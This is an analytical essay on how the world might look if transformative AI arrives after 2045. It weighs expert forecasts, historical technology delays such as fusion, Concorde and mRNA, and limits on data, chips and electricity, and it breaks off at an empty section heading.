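# What worlds with late-arriving transformative AI would look like

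## What "transformative" and "late" mean, and how to work through the question

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Specialists disagree widely about when it will arrive. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). *Views on when AGI comes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a much later median estimate of about 2075 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

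The arrival date of transformative AI matters to anyone who funds long-horizon investments, meaning spending or work whose main benefits come twenty or more years later, such as a grain reserve or a new field of research. Those benefits may come before or after AI has transformed the world. Even if they come before, the world will have changed in ways that depend partly on why AI was slow to transform it.

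### What counts as transformative

The definition above follows Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord looks for the point at which AI brings civilisation-scale changes. His three examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. His forecast uses the first and third.

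He sets the bar there because plans that pay off before that point have a fair chance of working as intended, while events are likely to disrupt those that pay off later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he described the threshold as a way to track the deadline for having an impact.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord also posted *Broad Timelines*, a reader objected that its three examples are vague and differ a good deal from one another. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over", as they already do over whether AGI exists. Ord agreed that the examples are vague and might not happen at the same time, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. With "AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs", for example, forecasters would get stuck on the last 1%, some of which people may reserve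 for humans because of legal responsibility. They would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline they care about.

Ord's reply seems right for planning purposes. But in the very worlds that matter here, AI might meet some of the examples and not others, such as by pushing many people out of work without doubling the pace of discovery. In those cases, the test is whether AI doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

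The same world can count as late under one threshold and early under another. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, a small sample, and described AGI to them as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The Romanian outlet Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) that 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, which rules out a late arrival in their view.

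Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use a much stricter definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They estimate a 0.4% chance of that by 2043. Under their definition, even widespread superhuman AI would not count as transformative if it were too expensive.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave different dates for when machines could do every task and when they would have taken over every job. It suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the questions. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that all human jobs would be automated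 by 2116.

*Preparing despite uncertainty*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that even if AGI takes thirty years, large changes will still come in stages before then, as narrower systems reshape institutions.

### Where 2045 falls among the forecasts

Late arrival means no transformative AI by the end of 2045. The cutoff is a convention, and a world where transformative AI arrives in 2044 would differ little from one where it arrives in 2046. 2045 is a useful cutoff because it is nearly twenty years away, about as long as a long-term investment begun now needs to mature, and because it falls in the middle of expert opinion.

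Ord's median arrival date is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance on either side, and he gives about a 20% chance to the next five years. He does not give a probability for late arrival, after 2045, but a lognormal curve fitted to his figures puts it at roughly a third, perhaps a little more.

Another group expects this outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it was that more than half of the institute's own panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly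 non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread, because it leaves out the one chance in five that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying through by 0.8 puts that back:

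| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Interpolating between the rows gives a 50% chance of arrival by the late 2050s and about a 30% chance by the end of 2045, which leaves about 70% for late arrival. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers. The question also concerns agreement among panellists, which could come after the event itself. The institute's AGI also differs from Ord's transformative AI, since a system could fully meet the institute's definition and still be too expensive or too scarce to double the pace of science.

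These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but such a slowdown is one way AI could arrive late.

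Rapid gains on benchmarks don't establish when transformative AI will arrive either. Epoch AI notes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that a person can expect such gains and still expect a long wait, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how much progress is still needed. Ege Erdil, who reasons this way, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work when Ord wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors and a leading proponent of early dates, then had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran past 2050. His forecast has since moved earlier.

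### Why the cause of the delay matters

Ord also argues that the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more the world will have changed by then, partly through foreseeable trends and partly through chance. If it arrived in 2035, his example, the United States would be in the presidential term after next. The core technology might be new, since large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Other companies might lead, perhaps because a bubble had burst and ruined the early movers. Export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan. Unemployment might be in double digits, with voters angry about AI. People who had spent years warning about AI might have lost credibility because the effects they warned of had not happened.

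He added in the interview that America might no longer be an ally of Europe, which is relevant to whether Europe should build its own AI.

Most of this is persuasive and would hold for almost any long wait. But the list also includes a burst bubble and an invasion of Taiwan, either of which could cause the wait as well as happen during it. That makes them more likely in late worlds than in the future overall.

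To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan before 2045 is 15%, and that AI arrives late in 80% of the futures with such a war and 35% of those without. The probability of late arrival is then 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.35, or about 42%, of which 12 points come from futures with a war. The chance of a war among late worlds is therefore about 29%, nearly double the original 15%. A planner who pictures 2045 as today plus twenty years of gradual change will miss this. So will one who pictures a single average late world, because averaging a rich country where AI has merely stalled with a country recovering from a nuclear war doesn't describe any world that could exist.

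Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew up an early list of such causes. They put the odds of avoiding derailment at 70% for human regulation, 90% for delay caused by AI itself (by advising caution, for example), 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions, which multiply to about 38%. They separately put the chance of building enough chips and power stations at 46%. These figures date from 2023 and are not a current forecast, and the two concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. One of their arguments has held up better than the numbers. They rated regulation and war as more likely because they assumed AI was advancing and that governments and rivals would react, so rapid progress can itself cause delay.

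Six routes to late arrival cover most of the ground:

- A plateau: AI stays powerful and widely used for a long period but falls short of transformative, because the remaining abilities turn out to be much harder to build.
- A shortage: data, chips or electricity run short, and AI systems stop growing at the rate that drove earlier progress.
- A crash: share prices fall and investors' retreat becomes an AI winter, a period of years in which funding for and interest in AI research collapse.
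- A pause: governments agree to halt or slow development, perhaps through a compute cap, an enforced limit on the amount of calculation that developers may use to train an AI system or may hold.
- A war over Taiwan: fighting or a blockade cuts the world off from the factories that make most of its advanced chips.
- A civilizational setback: a pandemic, a nuclear war or a similar catastrophe sets back science and industry across much of the world.

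### A foundation with three projects

A running example applies these routes to a decision. An imaginary foundation must choose in 2027 how to divide its money among three projects until 2047. The first would develop food supplies that could feed people if a war or an eruption ruined harvests. The second would build up health systems in poor countries, with clinics, trained staff and reliable supplies. The third would train people in AI safety (making AI systems behave as intended) and governance (designing rules for them). Ord lists such training among the kinds of work that take a long time to produce benefits. Each project belongs to a different problem area. Every probability and weight in the example is illustrative.

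To compare the projects, the foundation needs to describe each late world in terms of the same five conditions. The first is how much money donors and governments have, which determines whether anyone will continue what the foundation starts. The second is which AI tools are available and at what price, since a cheap and capable medical assistant could change what a rural clinic needs. The third is relations between the great powers, which affect whether grain and medicines cross borders and whether rules on AI can be international. The fourth is danger from war and disease, which affects the food project most directly and the health project a good deal. The fifth is public trust in warnings about AI. Governments may be eager to hire graduates of the training project after an international pause, but hard to interest after twenty years in which the predicted upheaval did not come.

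The work then goes in six steps.

1. Estimate how long each route could delay AI. The answer depends on when AI would otherwise have come: a three-year interruption makes an arrival due in 2043 late, and does no such thing to one due in 2030.
2. Describe the world that each route leaves behind, using the five conditions.
3. Weight the routes by how likely each is to be the reason for a late arrival. Routes can combine, as when a war brings on a shortage of chips.
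4. Check who has money in each world. A foundation whose endowment consists of AI shares might be poorest after a crash, when other donors are short as well.
5. Compare the investments across the weighted routes, noting which do well in several worlds and which depend on one.
6. Revise. Forecasts of AI move quickly and in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates later over the course of 2025 and pulled them earlier again in 2026. Hassabis went from five to ten years in December 2025 to two or three the following October. A foundation that fixed its plan on any one of those dates would have needed a new plan within the year.

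## Technologies forecast as imminent that came late or never

Forecasts of AI keep changing, but planners can check older technology forecasts against what happened. They can take what forecasters call the outside view by gathering technologies that informed people once expected soon, counting how many arrived on time, and finding out how late the others were and why. That gives a starting estimate of delay, which evidence about AI can then raise or lower.

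### Five technologies and their delays

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that fusion would supply useful electricity by 1975. According to Time's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted it was a conservative guess. When journalists at the next conference asked how long it would take now, he answered "twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

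No fusion plant sells electricity yet, more than fifty years after Bhabha's date. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, gives two main reasons. Plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion happens, was much harder to hold in a magnetic field than physicists had hoped, and funding fell short. In its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), ERDA, a US government energy agency, estimated how soon fusion would arrive at five funding levels. Maximum effort would produce a demonstration reactor around 1990, and the reference case would produce one in 1998. At the lowest level, a practical system "might never be built". Congress wrote a twenty-year, $20 billion programme into law in 1980, just as the energy crisis was ending, but later budgets never matched it.

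Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has some reason to blame the budget. Laser fusion, which compresses fuel pellets with lasers, had steadier funding from the US weapons programme. Its researchers aimed to get more energy out of a pellet than the lasers put in by around 2010, but first managed it in December 2022. Lack of money therefore explains only part of the delay. By the mid-1990s the US fusion programme was aiming for commercial plants in about 2040, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The expected wait had grown from 20 years to about 45 in the four decades since Bhabha spoke.

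Supersonic passenger flight failed for other reasons. American officials in the 1960s expected airlines to buy some 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Engineers solved the technical problem, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. They burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and the oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. Congress stopped funding Boeing's rival design in 1971, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the sonic boom. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) gives a purer case of weak demand, the automated department store, which is technically feasible but which few people want.

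Nuclear electricity arrived roughly on schedule but was not as cheap as forecast. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Construction costs rose steeply, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders. The obstacles varied a good deal by country, since France, where a state utility built a few standard designs in large numbers, eventually got about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

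How late self-driving cars were depends on what counts as arrival. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Self-driving cars were three years late if a taxi ride in one city counts, and at least nine if most people must be able to buy or hail one. Developers found rare situations far harder to automate than ordinary driving. In one such situation in 2018, an Uber test car killed a person walking a bicycle across a dark road. California suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, after an accident in 2023, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

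By contrast, funders lost interest in medicines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, while researchers were still trying to make them work. In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into a mouse's muscle made the muscle produce the protein it encoded. Progress was slow for years because the immune system reacted badly to the injected mRNA and cells quickly broke it down. The University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó, one of the scientists who persisted. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman published a way to change mRNA chemically that calmed the immune reaction, while other groups worked on fatty particles to carry mRNA into cells.

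When Covid-19 appeared, American health officials forecast a vaccine in 12 to 18 months. Many specialists thought this was optimistic, because the fastest vaccine developed until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised an mRNA vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Someone judging mRNA by its products in 2015 would have seen 25 years of failure and expected many more. Similarly, a long disappointing stretch in AI would not prove that the rest of the wait will be long.

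Sorting the causes shows which routes to late AI have precedents among these five technologies:

| Cause of delay | Where it appeared | Nearest AI route |
|---|---|---|
| Missing science | Fusion, self-driving cars, mRNA | Plateau |
| Cost | Supersonic flight, nuclear electricity | Plateau, or shortage if chips or power become too expensive |
| Regulation | Supersonic flight, nuclear electricity, self-driving cars | Pause |
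| Weak demand | Supersonic flight, nuclear electricity | Plateau, or crash if revenue disappoints investors |
| Lost funding | Fusion, supersonic flight, self-driving cars, mRNA | Crash |

Every technology appears at least twice, so a planner should expect the AI routes to overlap as well. None of the five closely resembles a war over Taiwan or a civilizational setback. The closest parallel is the 1973 oil shock, which made supersonic flight more expensive and slowed the growth in electricity demand, but also helped to raise fusion budgets. Conn (1999) argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that every large rise or fall in support for fusion followed an outside event, and that scientific results alone never produced a lasting rise. External shocks can also shorten delays, as when the pandemic brought mRNA vaccines forward.

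### How often confident forecasts came true

The five cases can't show how common delay is, because people remember fusion and Concorde for their disappointments. A fairer sample is a list written before the outcomes were clear. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each one from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction" that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, which meant at least a good prediction that had materialised.

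About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

How bad a result 45% is depends on how confident the two futurists were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean they expected nearly all the innovations to arrive or only that they thought each had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, settles this using a second list in the same book. Kahn and Wiener called its 25 entries "less likely" and described them as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which puts the top of the range at odds of five to one, or 83%. If they thought the first hundred were all more likely than that, they were badly overconfident.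 This reading of the book seems right to me, but nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

Older forecasts did about as well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it, and specialists did no better than other people. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a problem for forecasts of transformative AI, because "transformative" is a claim about effects.

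### Early forecasts of AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years later. Some early researchers had also believed that mastering chess would mean reaching the core of human thought. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so even an accurate forecast of its win would have misled anyone who took the win as a sign of general intelligence.

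Muehlhauser (2016) traced two of the most quoted forecasts from the period to their sources and found that they are weaker evidence than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but he added that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had other errors, including Alan Turing's first name.

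Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Others in the field were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level computing within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with a database of 257 predictions made since 1950 and kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

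They think this is because AI forecasters get no feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right, but someone who names a date twenty years away may never find out. They also separate "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Forecasts based on computing power assume that grind is enough, often without arguing for it.

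Fifteen failures is a small sample, and Armstrong had to use his judgement on many vague statements. Similar horizons also don't prove that the experts knew no more than the amateurs. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry about current forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional expert median of 2050 is 24 years away, within the same popular range.

### When forecasters were too slow

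Computing is the exception among the older forecasts. Albright judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication correct, a far higher share than for their full list. Kay likewise names electronics as the one field where projecting 1960s trends forward would have predicted too little progress.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a newer study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found the same split within a single group of forecasters. In 2022 the institute collected predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters, and by 2025 it could check 38 of its 172 questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with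 renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

That rule may work only over a few years. Luu, a programmer, graded the predictions of well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential trends continuing, an accuracy of 7%.

The institute's current panel has also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, during 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier systems together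 had already solved 3. The gain was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest.

A second miss is harder to explain away. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported 3.1 hours for a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

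Longer-range forecasts have moved too. The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and in late 2024 they gave the same chance by 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, while for fusion it had grown. The shorter wait for AI is some evidence of real progress, though only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied.

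Other forecasters have expected progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes an AI takeoff within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in its first year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that to 75%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests overstate AI's abilities. Data from inside OpenAI show that the length of real research tasks AI can handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolated test results implied. Todd found most forecasts of AI's abilities too slow, but he adds that he and most others were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters have predicted test scores poorly and done better on economic effects, which are closer to what "transformative"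 means.

### Turning the record into a starting estimate

The Kahn and Wiener results can be turned into a rough prior, a starting probability before looking at AI itself. Suppose a constant fraction of the technologies still missing arrives each year. If 55% are missing after 33 years, about 71% (0.55 raised to the power 19/33) would be missing after 19 years, the time from the end of 2026 to the end of 2045. For the computing forecasts, of which only 20% were missing, the same calculation gives about 40%.

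| Reference group | Chance of late arrival | Half of all arrivals within | If AI is still missing at the end of 2045, even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 forecasts | 71% | 38 years | about 2083 |
| Computers and communication | 40% | 14 years | about 2059 |

The last column follows from the constant rate, which implies that the expected remaining wait for a technology stays the same however long people have already waited. This assumption is crude, since fusion has done worse than it implies and mRNA much better. But it gives the foundation in the running example a reason to plan for transformative AI that hasn't arrived by 2045 and could still be decades away.

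This record can't be used to date transformative AI, because we can't tell from history which group AI belongs to. Business computers and satellite broadcasts extended things that already worked in 1967, while transformative AI may still need an insight that nobody has had. Even if the software keeps improving as quickly as computing has, changing the pace of science and industry will take power stations, permits and paying customers, the same things that held up reactors and supersonic airliners. A planner who thinks the software is the hard part should start nearer 40%, and one who thinks the other requirements are harder should start nearer 71%.

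## Estimating the delay from shortages of data, chips and electricity

Developers need power stations, permits and paying customers to build each new model, so these matter well before AI reaches the wider economy. Most progress since 2020 has come from more compute, better algorithms, and more or better data. If growth in any of these slows sharply, transformative AI could arrive much later than current trends imply.

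### How the three inputs combine

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public records of AI compute, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

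An algorithm that halves the compute needed to reach a given ability is as good as doubling the compute, so researchers multiply compute by the gain from better algorithms and call the result effective compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train. The newer model scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the gain from better algorithms is two to five times a year.

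Estimates of this rate vary widely. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues gave threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6. Part of the gap arises because they measure different things. The MIRI estimate tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an ability that another developer has already reached falls. Gundlach holds data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. The highest figures are a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody has built it yet and so there is no leader to copy.

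Algorithmic progress also seems to depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest appears only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. The researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models, so the exact share of progress that depends on scale is uncertain. But if they are roughly right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

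*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay from slower growth in compute. It assumes that effective compute determines how long a task AI can complete, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which themselves use compute. On these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the paper forecasts that AI able to complete month-long software tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on trend. The paper checks its theory on only two families of models, and it extrapolates a seven-month doubling time for task length, while METR's January 2026 measurements gave about three months for the period since 2024. A faster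 trend would bring the dates forward and shorten the delays.

Some slowdown is certain, because spending can't keep growing at its present rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was running at almost $40 billion a year, having grown about fourfold a year. Four more years of such growth would bring the bill to $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Much of the construction also relies on debt, which lenders can withdraw.

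Developers are also running out of room to increase training compute by training for longer, which is cheaper than buying more chips. Since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and thinks longer runs would not be worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers buy chips faster. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* thought growth had probably already dropped below fivefold.

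### Data

Developers first train language models on text that people have written, much of it from the web. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable text, images, audio and video at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, the fragments of words or pictures that a model processes. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats the estimate and puts the training runs it would support at 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach the bottom of that range in about 2028 and the top in about 2033.

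Text will run short sooner than video. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, places the shortage after 2028, and a comment under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that text may already be a problem at 2026 levels of compute. Both are informal estimates. Companies don't publish how much data they use or how fast that amount grows, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found almost no estimates of what they spend on data.

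The two main ways around the data shortage are synthetic data, which existing models write, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for each success. Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on text. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such tasks, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. He thinks better data is the most likely reason models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in the first stage of training, when models learn from text.

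But many valuable tasks cannot be checked quickly. 80,000 Hours (2025) contrasts diagnosing a patient, which AI can do, with guiding one through six months of treatment. A program runs or fails within seconds, but the result of a treatment plan takes months to appear and may have other causes. A shortage of data would therefore probably leave AI much better at programming and mathematics than at nursing or management, and AI would probably affect the pace of science less than its test scores suggest.

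### Chips and memory

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for computing power.

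The leading developers' compute has grown faster than this supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would double annually and reach 100% during 2027. Increasing their share would get harder well before then, because serving customers also takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, the units in which companies sell AI output, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A developer could still enlarge its biggest training run by cutting experiments, but it needs them to find better algorithms.

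The tightest parts of chip manufacturing appear to be advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing, so they can still get more of it by outbidding phone and computer makers. To get more packaging and memory, they have to wait for new factories, which take years to build. Most leading-edge processors come from Taiwan, and losing them would be far worse than any of these shortages.

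The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment holds up. This assumes that a single company could own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Several companies couldn't each own 40%, so industry-wide growth could slow earlier.

### Electricity and local opposition

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's, would likely be possible by 2030. It named electricity as the first limit developers would hit and chip manufacturing as the next. It also noted plans for data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has already reached about 1.1 gigawatts.

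The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Sites planned up to January 2028 imply growth of only about 2.2-fold a year from mid-2026, though companies may not have announced all their plans. The safety report estimates that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue.

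Larger sites usually take longer to build, which also slows growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that today's large clusters typically take one to two years to build, and a very large data centre up to three. Investors tend to check that one generation is profitable before funding the next. If they fund a tenfold increase in compute every two years, compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, but if each increase takes four years, it grows only 1.8-fold a year. Lead times can shrink, however. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but its newer figures show a large part of it ready by January 2028.

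Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, for example with gas turbines, but they still need local permission. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). Some of the 40 were advisory votes with no legal force. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where four communities banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres.

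A 25-megawatt cap rules out data centers anywhere near the size of New Carlisle, which draws more than forty times as much. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the limits mostly affect later ones. Two days after the vote, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028.

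If yearly additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of them delays growth by less than five months. Developers could also build elsewhere. OpenAI's partners plan a site in the United Arab Emirates with the computing power of two million H100s by January 2028.

Opposition would matter much more if it stopped annual additions from growing for years in many countries. The world's stock of AI compute would then grow about 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second, and more slowly after that. The votes don't show that this will happen, but 71% of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

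### What slower growth does to the arrival date

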